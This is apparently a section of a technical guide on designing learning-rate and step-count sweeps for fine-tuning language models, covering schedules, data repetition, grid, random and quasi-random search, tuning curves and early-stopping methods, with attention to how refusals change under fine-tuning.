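A constant schedule doubles the sum of the learning rates compared with cosine decay, for the same peak and number of steps. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two schedules by tuning Qwen3-8B with LoRA on two datasets, at three batch sizes and four learning rates. That gave six matched pairs of runs at each learning rate.

| Learning rate | Constant schedule compared with cosine decay |
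|---|---|
| 1e-4 | Loss lower by 0.0175 nats on average, and lower in all six pairs |
| 3e-4 | Loss lower by 0.0019 nats on average, with mixed results |
| 1e-3 | Loss higher by 0.0448 nats on average, and higher in all six pairs |
| 3e-3 | Final loss higher by 2.03 nats on average |

The result at 1e-4 fits the product of learning rate and step count well. That rate was too low for one pass through the data, and doubling the summed learning rate made up some of the shortfall. At 3e-3, the constant runs finished with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats higher than at their own best checkpoints.

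The constant runs at 1e-3 may have done badly because they moved the weights too far overall, or because their last steps were as large as their first. Comparing a constant rate of 5e-4 with cosine decay from 1e-3 would help to show which, because the learning rates in both schedules add up to the same total. Until someone runs that test, it is safest to use one schedule throughout a sweep and report it alongside the learning rate.

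### Repeating the data

Training for more steps eventually repeats examples. O'Neill and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples for 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, using a separate run with a full decay schedule for each length. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. An AI judge's scores on the trained task held steady or improved through eight epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would not have picked the best model for the task.

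Instruction-following, measured with IFEval, declined in about half the cases. IFEval checks whether replies obey explicit requests about things such as format. In the steepest reported decline, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before tuning, 0.73 after two epochs, and 0.34 after eight, so most of the loss came after the second epoch. IFEval does not test refusals, but the result shows that a general ability can keep declining while the score on the trained task looks good.

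A follow-up separated the effect of repetition from that of run length. Training on 10,000 examples with fewer passes, instead of 5,000 with more passes, lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Both runs in each comparison processed the same total number of examples, so repetition caused the difference, rather than the number of steps.

How far the weights move also seems to matter. In one eight-epoch test, a constant schedule reached about the same validation loss as a decaying one (0.13 against 0.14), but its IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. Both runs repeated the data the same number of times, but the sum of the learning rates was about twice as large with the constant schedule. This is consistent with the idea that side effects not measured by validation loss grow with the product of learning rate and step count, though the evidence is a single pair of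 runs.

The epoch study used one learning rate for each combination of model and dataset, so the limit of about two epochs may not hold at other rates. At a tenth of the rate used, the loss could plausibly keep falling for longer.

In the running example, each step uses 16 examples, so a 1,000-step run uses 16,000. With a dataset of 5,000 examples, the 100- and 300-step runs would finish within one epoch, while the 1,000-step run would last 3.2 epochs. Any difference between 300 and 1,000 steps could then come from extra movement of the weights or from repeated examples. A dataset of at least 16,000 examples avoids this problem. If the dataset is smaller, the experimenter should report epochs as well as steps.

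### What a ladder of run lengths costs

Run lengths, like learning rates, are best spaced by a constant ratio. This also keeps total compute low, because the longest run accounts for most of it. Runs of 100, 300 and 1,000 steps total 1,400 steps, or 1.4 times the longest run. Runs of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 steps total 1.875 times the longest run. If each run is q times as long as the one before, the total stays below q/(q − 1) times the longest run, however many shorter runs are included. For q = 2, that limit is twice the longest run.

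Five learning rates at three lengths therefore use as much training compute as 7 full runs, instead of 15. With evaluation included, the 15 runs take 7 + 8e full-run equivalents, where e is evaluation's share of a full run. That is about 10.4 in the running example, where e is 0.43. The four-length ladder takes 2.8 full-run equivalents per learning rate, including evaluation, compared with 2.1 for the three-length ladder. Saved checkpoints from a single long run would take less compute, but under a decaying schedule they cannot replace the shorter runs.

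*Determine the number of steps for each training run*, a chapter of Google's tuning playbook, advises never tuning the maximum number of steps within a study. It recommends choosing one value, saving checkpoints and looking at where in training the best checkpoint falls. If the best checkpoint always falls in the first 10% of training, the runs are much too long. If it consistently falls in the last 25%, longer runs with a retuned decay schedule might help. The chapter also warns that very long runs can seem necessary when every learning rate in the study is too low.

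This is good advice for finding one good model. It assumes that training longer cannot hurt, because the engineer can always go back to the best checkpoint. But going back protects only the score used to choose the checkpoint, and refusals may already have declined by that point in training. If the claim is about how safety changes with the amount of training, the number of steps is a scientific hyperparameter, so the experimenter has to vary it.

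Google suggests tuning on shorter runs first when there isn't enough compute for many long ones. Runs at about 10% of the final length are enough to answer many questions, though the conclusions may not hold even at 20% of that length. Warmup length, the number of steps over which the learning rate climbs to its peak, is likely to carry over to longer runs, but the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to carry over perfectly.

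### Full grid, diagonal band and cross

An experimenter who cannot afford all 15 combinations has to decide which to leave out. One option is a diagonal band, which pairs high rates with short runs and low rates with long ones:

- 100 steps at 3e-4, 1e-3 and 3e-3
- 300 steps at 1e-4, 3e-4 and 1e-3
- 1,000 steps at 3e-5, 1e-4 and 3e-4

Another option is a cross, which varies the learning rate and the step count separately around one central setting. With a centre of 3e-4 and 300 steps, the cross includes all five rates at 300 steps and all three step counts at 3e-4. The compute figures below are for one condition and one seed.

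| Design | Runs | Training only (full runs) | With evaluation (full-run equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 15 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Diagonal band | 9 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Cross | 7 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Cross plus 1e-3 at 1,000 steps | 8 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

The band directly tests whether results depend only on the product of learning rate and step count. If they do, the three runs that share each product (about 0.03, 0.1 or 0.3) should score alike despite their different lengths, apart from seed noise. The band is less suited to finding the best learning rate, because its rates fall tenfold from the shortest runs to the longest, while the best rate probably falls by a factor of about two. If the best rate is 1e-3 at 100 steps and 5e-4 at 1,000, the band's highest rate for the longest runs is too low. Using 1e-4, 3e-4 and 1e-3 at 1,000 steps, and the three highest rates at both shorter lengths, would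 suit that search better with the same compute.

The cross takes the least compute of any design, but it cannot detect an interaction between learning rate and step count. Let x and t be the number of grid points by which a run's learning rate and step count differ from the centre. The simplest interaction adds a term c × x × t to the score. Every run in the cross has x = 0 or t = 0, so this term is always zero and the results don't depend on c.

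This matters most for safety when damage requires both a high learning rate and a long run. Suppose refusals collapse once learning rate × steps reaches 1. In the full grid, only the 1,000-step runs at 1e-3 and 3e-3 reach that threshold. The largest product is 0.9 in the cross and 0.3 in the band, so both designs would miss the collapse and make the model look safe.

Adding one run to the cross, at 1e-3 for 1,000 steps, would reveal this collapse. It also completes a square of four runs, from which the experimenter can estimate the interaction:

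interaction = score(1e-3, 1,000) − score(1e-3, 300) − score(3e-4, 1,000) + score(3e-4, 300)

With one run at each setting and seed noise σ, this estimate has a standard deviation of 2σ, so it can reveal a collapse but not a subtle interaction.

Even the full grid has gaps. If measured harm is highest at 300 steps, the true peak could be anywhere between 100 and 1,000. A sharp change between two neighbouring learning rates is equally hard to locate. A fourth run length may therefore be more useful than a fifth learning rate for supporting a claim that behaviour follows a particular curve.

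### How one-axis sweeps can disagree

Two early studies disagreed about whether training for more epochs makes a model more harmful, which shows why the omitted combinations matter. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for more epochs did not make it more harmful. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on grade-school mathematics for one to six epochs and found that harmful answers generally increased with more epochs.

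A simple example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose harmful answers become more common as training wears down refusals, and then less common as the model loses the ability to answer anything well. Suppose also that only the product of rate and steps matters. With invented percentages, three sweeps over run length could look like this:

| Learning rate | 100 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps | Apparent conclusion |
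|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 3% | 8% | 20% | Longer training increases harm |
| 1e-3 | 20% | 35% | 25% | Harm peaks and then declines |
| 3e-3 | 35% | 25% | 10% | Longer training reduces harm |

All three rows come from the same curve, and each conclusion is correct at its own learning rate.

The real results are more complicated. Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs at a fixed learning rate and batch size, and separately varied the learning rate and batch size while training for one epoch. Their Alpaca dataset had about 50,000 examples, which gives the approximate step counts and products below.

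| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Rate × steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 128 | 1 | 390 | 0.008 | 16.1% |
| 2e-5 | 128 | 3 | 1,170 | 0.023 | 16.7% |
| 2e-5 | 128 | 5 | 1,960 | 0.039 | 13.0% |
| 5e-5 | 128 | 1 | 390 | 0.020 | 34.2% |
| 2e-5 | 16 | 1 | 3,130 | 0.063 | 23.6% |
| 5e-5 | 16 | 1 | 3,130 | 0.157 | 46.4% |

The product of learning rate and step count is not enough to predict harm in these results. Three epochs at 2e-5 and one epoch at 5e-5 have nearly the same product, but the second produced twice as many harmful answers. Adding epochs made no difference, while raising the learning rate doubled the harm, so someone who varied only one of them would be misled about the effect of training harder. Extra steps from smaller batches did increase harm, but smaller batches also have noisier gradients, so that comparison does not isolate the effect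 of step count.

Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting made the model worse at everything, including answering harmful questions. Their measure counts only answers that receive the judge's top score, so a model that complies badly would look safer. Lyu and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 83% to 26%. Training on their mathematics data raised accuracy on that task from 20% to 33%, and harmful answers to one set of direct requests rose from 2.75% to 11.00%.

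Later results are also mixed. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training for three epochs instead of one seldom changed compliance with harmful English prompts much. Compliance fell in some other languages, perhaps because the models had become less capable. Fraser and colleagues saw no such fall on Alpaca at 2e-5, the learning rate used in the 2023 epoch sweep. Their benchmark counts any substantial help with an unsafe request, so it may be less sensitive to a decline in answer quality. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their models generally became safer again after two epochs, but also that an automated judge labelled many incoherent replies unsafe, so lost ability can raise or lower a safety score.

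The two original studies also differed in learning rate (2e-5 versus 1e-4), prompt format and test questions. The prompt format alone could hide the trend. When Lyu and colleagues trained without a safety instruction but included one during testing, harmful answers stayed rare however long they trained. They say they didn't try more hyperparameters because evaluating one model on one set of harmful prompts cost more than five dollars.

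Training on both datasets at both learning rates, for one epoch and for five, could narrow down the cause. This would take eight runs per seed, all with the same prompt format and test questions. If the trend over epochs differed between datasets at both learning rates, the data would be the more likely explanation. If it differed between learning rates on both datasets, the original disagreement would probably have come from each group using only one learning rate.

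## Grid, random and quasi-random search

The full grid, the diagonal band and the cross all reuse the same few learning rates at different step counts. Random search instead draws each run's settings independently from a chosen range, so no two runs share a learning rate. Its reputation for beating grids comes from searches over many more than two hyperparameters.

### The argument against grids

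Bergstra and Bengio (2012) made the standard argument for random search over grid search in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. They argue that only a few hyperparameters have much effect on any one task, but researchers have to search over all of them because they can't tell in advance which ones matter. A grid tests few distinct values of each. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a 3×3 grid tests three values of it in nine runs, while nine random draws test nine. The waste grows with the number of hyperparameters. A grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters takes 256 runs and still tests only four values of whichever one matters.

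To check the first two premises, Bergstra and Bengio trained small neural networks on eight image-classification datasets, such as handwritten digits on cluttered backgrounds. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how sharply the score changes with each hyperparameter. Between one and four of the seven hyperparameters they analysed mattered, depending on the dataset. The learning rate mattered on every dataset, but the others varied. The number of hidden units mattered on one dataset, and the penalty on large weights mattered on two others.

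An earlier study had tuned the same kind of network with grids averaging 100 runs per dataset. Random search over the same seven hyperparameters matched or beat those grids with 8 runs. When Bergstra and Bengio also let random search choose how to preprocess the images, it needed 32 runs to beat the grids consistently, but with 64 or more it found better models than the search over seven hyperparameters had.

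Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older type of model with up to 32 hyperparameters. The earlier study had tuned these networks by combining grids with manual adjustment, using 41 runs on average. With 128 runs, random search did better than this approach on one dataset, equally well on four and worse on three. An expert who learns from earlier runs can therefore beat random search, which doesn't use their results.

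Bergstra and Bengio concede that random search is slightly less efficient than grid search when there are few hyperparameters, and they describe grids as reliable in one or two dimensions. They also say that a researcher who knew which hyperparameters would matter could design a suitable grid. Someone planning a learning-rate sweep usually does know this, so the case for random search can't rest on the important hyperparameters being unknown in advance.

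### What random placement costs

Suppose the logarithm of the learning rate is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the range, and the best rate is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. If the loss is quadratic near its minimum, the expected regret is proportional to the mean squared distance from the best rate to the nearest rate tried.

For a grid, divide the range into n equal cells and try the midpoint of each. The spacing is 1/n, and the mean squared distance to the nearest midpoint is a twelfth of its square, as before:

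1/(12n²)

With random search, n points divide the range into n + 1 gaps of unequal length. The best rate falls in a gap of length g with probability g. If the gap has a tried rate at both ends, the mean squared distance to the nearer one is g²/12. In the two outermost gaps only one end has a tried rate, so the mean square is g²/3. The average of g³ over random placements is 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)), and adding up the gaps gives

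(½ + 3/(n + 1))/((n + 2)(n + 3))

For large n this is six times the grid's value. Random search does worse because it leaves some wide gaps, and the best rate is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one.

The table converts the mean squares into regret for a two-decade range, using the curvature from the prompt-classifier experiment (8.6 points). The nine-run designs have two axes, but only the learning rate matters.

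| Runs | Placement | Mean squared distance | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cell midpoints | 0.0033 | 0.3 |
| 5 | Even spacing with a point at each end, as in the running example | 0.0052 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Random | 0.018 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 3×3 grid of cell midpoints | 0.0093 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Random | 0.0061 | 0.6 |
| 9 | Nine different cell midpoints | 0.0010 | 0.1 |

On one axis, the grid of midpoints is about five times better than random search, which would need 13 runs to match the grid's 5. The running example's grid loses some of this advantage because it includes the ends of the range, but those points help show whether the range is wide enough.

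When a sweep covers two hyperparameters but only the learning rate matters, random search beats a 3×3 grid, as Bergstra and Bengio argued. However, nine evenly spaced learning rates do about six times better than nine random ones. The grid therefore does badly because it tests each learning rate three times, which can be avoided without choosing values at random.

The 3×3 grid also regains its advantage if both axes matter equally. Its mean squared distance is then 0.0185 (twice 0.0093), compared with more than 0.03 for nine random points. This case is more relevant to safety research than to ordinary tuning, because step count can have a large effect on refusals even when it barely shifts the best learning rate for task loss.

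### Spreading points without repeating values

Some designs test a different value in every run and still cover each axis evenly. The simplest is a Latin hypercube. It divides each axis into as many cells as there are runs, shuffles the order of the cells separately for each axis, and pairs them up, so every cell on every axis gets exactly one run. The usual version picks a random value inside each cell instead of the midpoint, which raises the nine-run figure from 0.0010 to about 0.0016. An unlucky shuffle can still put all the points close to a diagonal.

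Quasi-random sequences spread points over all the axes together. The Halton sequence finds the position of run k on an axis by writing k in some number base and putting its digits in reverse order after the point. In base 2, the numbers 1 to 5 are 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101. Reversing the digits gives 0.1, 0.01, 0.11, 0.001 and 0.101 in binary, or 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125 and 0.625 in decimal. On a log scale from 3e-5 to 3e-3, these positions give learning rates of 3e-4, 9.5e-5, 9.5e-4, 5.3e-5 and 5.3e-4. Each new run falls in one of the wider gaps left by earlier runs. A second axis uses base 3 so that its values don't move in step with the first.

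These five rates have a mean squared distance of 0.0077, which is better than random search but worse than a five-point grid. However, the sequence is easy to extend. If the budget grows from five runs to seven, the next two positions are 0.375 and 0.875, which makes all seven runs evenly spaced. Extending a five-point grid to seven evenly spaced points over the same range would require moving most of the existing points.

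With several axes, quasi-random sequences have a clearer advantage over grids. Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues proved in *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (2017) that irrelevant hyperparameters worsen a grid's coverage of the important ones, but don't change how fast coverage improves with more runs under random search or a Halton sequence. They recommend a variant called the Hammersley set, with its digits scrambled and all points shifted by the same random amount. Before the shift, the values on one axis are exact cell midpoints, so assigning the learning rate to that axis would produce the nine stratified values in the table.

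Bousquet and colleagues also tested these methods on language models of the time, tuning five hyperparameters. Both Latin hypercubes and the scrambled Hammersley set beat random search more often than not at every budget. Latin hypercubes did better with fewer than 11 runs and the Hammersley set with more, so the researchers lean towards Latin hypercubes for budgets under 10 runs. In an earlier simulation, Bergstra and Bengio found Latin hypercubes no better than random search. But the simulated task was to hit a target filling 1% of a three- or five-dimensional space, where covering each axis evenly probably helps less.

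Google's *Quasi-random search*, another chapter of its tuning playbook, recommends these sequences for exploration, when the aim is to understand how the settings affect the result. It describes them as "jittered, shuffled grid search" and accepts an ordinary grid for one or two dimensions. Most of its reasons apply to any design that fixes all its runs in advance:

- Researchers can change the objective afterwards without retraining. If a project first ranks its runs by validation loss and later decides to rank them by refusals, the runs still cover the whole range. An adaptive search would have concentrated them where validation loss was low.
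- The edge rule is more reliable. With an adaptive search, the best run may be at the edge only because a few unlucky early runs led the search away from the middle.
- Other researchers can repeat the search without the same software, because only the even coverage matters.
- All the runs can go at once, since none depends on another's result.

### The chance of finding a good setting

With random search, it is easy to calculate how likely a given number of trials is to find a good setting. If a fraction p of the search range counts as good, each trial misses it with probability 1 − p, and the chance that at least one of k independent trials hits it is

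1 − (1 − p)^k

In random search, 59 trials give a 95% chance of trying at least one of the best 5% of settings, while five trials give only a 23% chance. For the best 20% of settings, 14 trials are enough for a 95% chance. These figures hold for any number of hyperparameters and any shape of loss surface.

Its weakness is that "the best 5%" refers to a share of the range, not to closeness to the best score. If most learning rates in the range are very poor, even the top 5% may include mediocre settings. Widening the range also makes a good setting harder to find. If all the good learning rates lie within one decade, a four-decade range needs about twice as many trials as a two-decade range for the same chance of finding one.

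For a learning-rate sweep, p can be the fraction of the search range that the basin covers. A basin that spans a factor of √10 covers a quarter of a two-decade range. Five random rates have a 76% chance of including at least one in the basin, and 11 are needed to reach 95%. The running example's grid has the same √10 spacing, so one of its five rates always falls in the basin. This guarantee depends on the good learning rates forming a single unbroken band, which is reasonable to assume for task loss. A safety score, however, might be bad only in a narrow range that falls between two grid points. A random search of the same size could easily miss that range too, so a search that finds no failure is limited evidence of safety.

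### Tuning curves

A method that needs 50 runs to reach its best score may be worse in practice than one that comes close to that score in 5. A tuning curve makes this visible by plotting the best score found so far against the number of trials. For random search, let F(y) be the probability that a single trial scores y or less. The best of k trials scores y or less only if all k do, which has probability F(y)^k. The median tuning curve plots, for each k, the score at which this probability equals one half. For k = 5, that is the 87th percentile of single-trial scores.

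Estimates of this curve can be badly wrong without warning. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two kinds of text classifier using 25 random trials of each. In one sample, the second classifier overtook the first after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator, but in another sample of the same size it never overtook the first.

They therefore developed confidence bands for the whole curve. The method ranks the n trials from lowest to highest score. If scores are continuous, the value of F at the i-th lowest score follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n + 1 − i, regardless of how the scores are distributed. The method uses these beta distributions to find upper and lower limits for F that hold at every score simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 80%. Raising the limits to the power k gives limits for the distribution of the best score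 in k trials. The bootstrap, a common alternative, resamples the observed trials, but as k grows, its bands contain the true curve far less often than they should.

The bands require many trials. In tests with DeBERTaV3, the text classifier from the earlier fine-tuning experiment, bounding the first k points of the curve at 80% confidence took about 6.25 × k trials. To compare two methods for a user who can run five trials, a researcher would therefore need about 31 trials of each. If all 62 runs were full length, they would exceed the running example's budget of 48 full-run equivalents. The comparison can still be clear when the difference between methods is larger. With 48 trials of each model, there was strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 beat its predecessor at every tuning budget, and DeBERTaV3 reached high accuracy after only two to six trials.

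Assuming a quadratic loss surface makes the bands narrower, but they are only as reliable as the quadratic fit. Lourie and colleagues (2025) fitted a quadratic to 48 trials and got bands that extended beyond 48 trials, while the assumption-free bands became uninformative after 8 trials.

Both kinds of band need independent random trials, so they don't work for a grid. The curve also depends on the search range, because any method looks easy to tune if its range is narrow and well placed. Researchers who choose the ranges for both their own method and a baseline may have a much better idea of where to search for their own.

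### How many settings a small model needs

Small models can need a large search. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters from scratch. They drew values for seven hyperparameters at random, including learning rates from 1e-5 to 1e-1. They then used the best results from models of up to 34 million parameters to fit a scaling law, which predicts loss from model size and the amount of data.

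| Settings tried at each model size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | No law visible |
| 16 | Not reliable enough to estimate |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but predicts larger models imprecisely |
| 256 | Accurate |

With too few settings, the best result at each model size depended partly on luck, which hid the trend. The same could happen in any study that compares tuned results across model sizes, including one on whether larger models keep more of their refusals.

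Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. By the hit formula, a 95% chance of finding such a setting takes 37 trials for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. This standard is loose, though, because at four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token, or 28 times the 0.01-nat increase in loss that O'Neill and colleagues reported from using one LoRA rate everywhere.

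The number of hyperparameters that effectively mattered also fell as model size increased, eventually to one. If that number is γ and there is no seed noise, the expected gap between the best of M random trials and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Other things being equal, a search that takes 100 trials when γ is 2 takes about 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3. When γ is 1, the gap shrinks as 1/M², as regret does for random search on one axis.

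It is unclear how much of this applies to fine-tuning. The models started from random weights, and the largest was about a thirtieth the size of the running example's 8-billion-parameter model. The learning rates covered four orders of magnitude instead of two. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, which probably makes a usable setting easier to find. The limited evidence from fine-tuning supports this. DeBERTaV3 had only one hyperparameter that effectively mattered, and a single LoRA learning rate worked well across nine models. The table therefore does not show that an 8-billion-parameter LoRA sweep needs 256 settings.

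The trend with size still matters for projects that run pilots on small models to save money. The pilot may need more settings than the main experiment, and a method that looks fragile in the pilot may be much less fragile at full size. The results cover only pre-training loss, so they don't show that refusals become less sensitive to the learning rate as models grow.

### When to share a grid

Comparing two conditions is less noisy if both use the same settings. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of τ across settings and σ across seeds. If each condition has n runs at its own randomly drawn settings, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(2(σ² + τ²)/n). If they share the same n settings and respond to them in the same way, the effects of the settings cancel and the standard deviation is √(2σ²/n). With τ = 5 points, σ = 1 point and n = 5, sharing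 settings reduces the standard deviation from 3.2 points to 0.6.

Comparing the best run from each condition has a similar problem. Google resampled 100 tuning runs of an image classifier to simulate smaller searches. Even with 20 runs per search, lucky and unlucky searches probably differed by more than the usual variation between seeds. Two conditions with separate random draws could therefore differ noticeably just because one had a luckier search.

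Shared settings can be drawn at random instead of from a grid. Bergstra and Bengio recommend drawing one set of random values for the other hyperparameters and reusing it for every value of the one under study. Lourie and colleagues did much the same in 2026 when they compared two placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network at a stable scale. They reused the first design's settings for the second and added more because the second was harder to tune.

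A grid also makes the response curve easy to read because the earlier formulas for curvature and interaction apply directly to its points. If all 15 runs used different learning rates, a difference in results between 300 and 1,000 steps could come from either the learning rate or the step count.

For the running example, these benefits outweigh the lost efficiency. If the best rate is the same at every step count, spreading the 15 runs over 15 evenly spaced rates would cut the average regret from about 0.5 points to less than 0.1. But that gain is smaller than a seed noise of one point, and the experimenter would lose every matched comparison between step counts.

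Even a shared grid can favour one condition by accident. If ordinary LoRA does best at exactly 1e-3 and a protective variant does best halfway between 3e-4 and 1e-3, the grid understates the variant's best result by about 1.4 points at the curvature used above, but not ordinary LoRA's. When the measured difference between conditions is no larger than that, the experimenter should add an intermediate rate for both.

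The conditions may also need very different learning rates, as LoRA and full fine-tuning do. A single set of rates covering both would waste runs on each, so it is better to try the same multiples of each method's default rate, such as 1/10, 1/3, 1, 3 and 10.

A full grid is no longer justified once the search includes several more hyperparameters. Adding LoRA rank, batch size and weight decay at three values each would increase the sweep from 15 points to 405. A quasi-random set or Latin hypercube is then the better choice, and every condition can still use the same points. These points can be split equally among the same three step counts.

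## Refining in stages and stopping weak runs early

Grids and quasi-random sets fix all their runs in advance. A search can instead run in rounds, using early results to choose later runs or stop weak ones. For a learning-rate sweep, this usually saves less compute than people expect, and early results can favour the wrong setting.

### Coarse-to-fine search

The usual procedure is:

1. Run a wide grid with coarse spacing, such as one rate per decade.
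2. If the best rate is at either end, apply the edge rule until it has a worse neighbour on each side.
3. Add a new rate on each side of the best one, halfway to its neighbours on a log scale. Repeat until the spacing is fine enough.

One rate per decade over D decades takes D + 1 runs, and each halving of the spacing adds two more. After k halvings the total is D + 1 + 2k, while a plain grid with the same final spacing needs D × 2^k + 1.

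| Range | Final spacing | Coarse-to-fine runs | Plain grid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decades | Half a decade (ratio 3.2) | 5 | 5 |
| Two decades | Quarter of a decade (ratio 1.8) | 7 | 9 |
| Four decades | Half a decade | 7 | 9 |
| Four decades | Quarter of a decade | 9 | 17 |

In the running example, the coarse points would be 3e-5, 3e-4 and 3e-3. If 3e-4 is best, the next two are 1e-4 and 1e-3, which completes the original five-point grid, so the search takes two rounds instead of one and saves no runs. Refining to a quarter of a decade saves two runs compared with a full grid at that spacing, but the spacing is too fine to be justified with seed noise of one point and the curvature used earlier. Coarse-to-fine search is most useful when the range is wide, for instance when a new training method has no established default.

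The final learning rate can come from a curve fitted to all the runs, which gives one lucky result less influence than picking the best single run. In their pre-training sweeps for *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck and colleagues first trained a 350-million-parameter model at five rates a factor of two apart, then twice added halfway points around the best one. They fitted a parabola to loss against log learning rate and took its minimum. With a curvature of 8.6 points and seed noise of one point, three single runs spaced by √10 around the minimum would locate it with a standard error of about 7%.

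### When noise misdirects the search

Suppose two coarse points truly differ by d times the seed noise σ, with one run at each. The difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the worse point looks better with probability

Φ(−d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 24% when the points differ by one σ and 8% when they differ by two.

Many of these mistakes are harmless. If the loss curve is symmetric, the two best coarse points lie on either side of the optimum, so the next round tries the rate between them whichever one is chosen. Mistakes are more harmful when the curve is lopsided. In O'Neill and colleagues' LoRA sweep, the best rate was 1e-3 and training often failed at 3e-3. With a curve like that, a coarse grid of 3e-5, 3e-4 and 3e-3 may have only two usable points, both below the optimum. If noise made 3e-5 look better than 3e-4, the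 next round would try 3e-6, 1e-5 and 1e-4, but not 1e-3.

A simple precaution is to treat points within two σ of the best as tied and refine around all of them. For two neighbouring points, this takes one extra run. It reduces the chance of dropping a point that is truly one σ better from 24% to about 2%.

Choosing the worse of two points adds little to task loss on average. The expected regret is dσ × Φ(−d/√2), which never exceeds about a quarter of σ. The same mistake can have a much larger effect on refusals, causing the model to lose many of them.

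### Successive halving

Successive halving starts many settings, trains them briefly, discards the worse half and gives the rest more training. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, adapted it for hyperparameter tuning from earlier work on choosing among uncertain options. With 16 settings and a full length of 1,000 steps, it could go like this:

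| Settings | Steps reached | Full runs if each round restarts | Full runs if survivors continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 125 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 250 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 500 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 5 |

Training all 16 settings to the end would take 16 full runs. Jamieson and Talwalkar's version continues the surviving runs, so it has the lower total.

These totals count only training. Successive halving needs about twice as many evaluations as training everything to the end, and the two researchers recognise that this can be a problem when evaluation takes a lot of compute. In the running example, a full safety evaluation makes up 43% of the compute for a full run. Halving on the safety score would require 30 evaluations and, with restarts, use as much compute as 17.5 full runs, more than the 16 it was meant to reduce. Continuing runs instead of restarting them would lower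 the total only to 15.8. The method therefore saves much compute only if a score that takes little compute, such as validation loss, decides which runs survive.

Halving also helps little when learning rate is the only hyperparameter being searched. Eight full runs can cover two orders of magnitude, with rates spaced by a factor of about two. Sixteen rates over the same range would be too close together to tell apart given seed noise. Halving makes more sense when the search also covers rank, batch size and weight decay.

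The method assumes that a setting's early rank predicts its final rank. Jamieson and Talwalkar describe when this assumption is safe. Suppose that after t steps every run's loss is within γ(t) of its final value. If two settings' final losses differ by g, their current order matches their final order once γ(t) is less than g/2. Settings with similar final losses therefore take longer runs to tell apart. Nobody knows γ(t) in advance, so we can't confirm that the search kept the best setting.

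### Hyperband and model-based search

Successive halving requires choosing between training many settings briefly and training a few for longer. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) hedges by trying several versions of this trade-off. In the paper's example, the longest run is 81 passes through the data. The most aggressive version starts by training 81 settings for one pass each and keeps a third of them after every round. The most cautious trains five settings for all 81 passes and stops none early. Three more versions lie in between, so the whole procedure takes about five times the compute of a single version.

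In a test on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the second most aggressive version did best, and Hyperband did almost as well without anyone having to pick that version in advance. On three larger image datasets, with eight hyperparameters, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search, but on one of the three, a model-based search with early stopping did better than Hyperband. Most fine-tuning projects don't have enough compute to run five versions of the same search, and would gain little from doing so with only one or two hyperparameters to tune.

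Model-based search uses completed runs to choose the next setting. A common example, TPE (the tree-structured Parzen estimator), divides past runs into a good group and a poor group, estimates how each group is distributed over the search range, and proposes settings that are much more typical of the good group than of the poor group. It needs some initial runs before these estimates are useful, and it works best when later runs start after earlier results are in. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) compared TPE, random search and several other methods in simulations built from completed fine-tuning runs. They tested budgets as small as about two full runs and concluded that adaptive methods can beat random search if the budget is large enough.

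AI systems can also choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on a set of AI research tasks (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

### Short runs favour different learning rates

Lu, Chiang and Sha (2019) point out in *Hyper-parameter Tuning under a Budget Constraint* that the best setting depends on the length of training. When a short run is used to choose a learning rate, the direction of the bias seems to depend on how that run ends.

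A short run that completes its own decay schedule tends to favour a higher learning rate than a longer run. In Bjorck and colleagues' experiments with a 50-million-parameter model, the best rate fell from 1.54e-3 at 25 billion tokens to 6.06e-4 at 100 billion. Using the best rate from 100 billion tokens for an 800-billion-token run gave an error of more than 250%. Extrapolating from the three shortest run lengths reduced the error to 10–15%, so this bias is fairly easy to correct.

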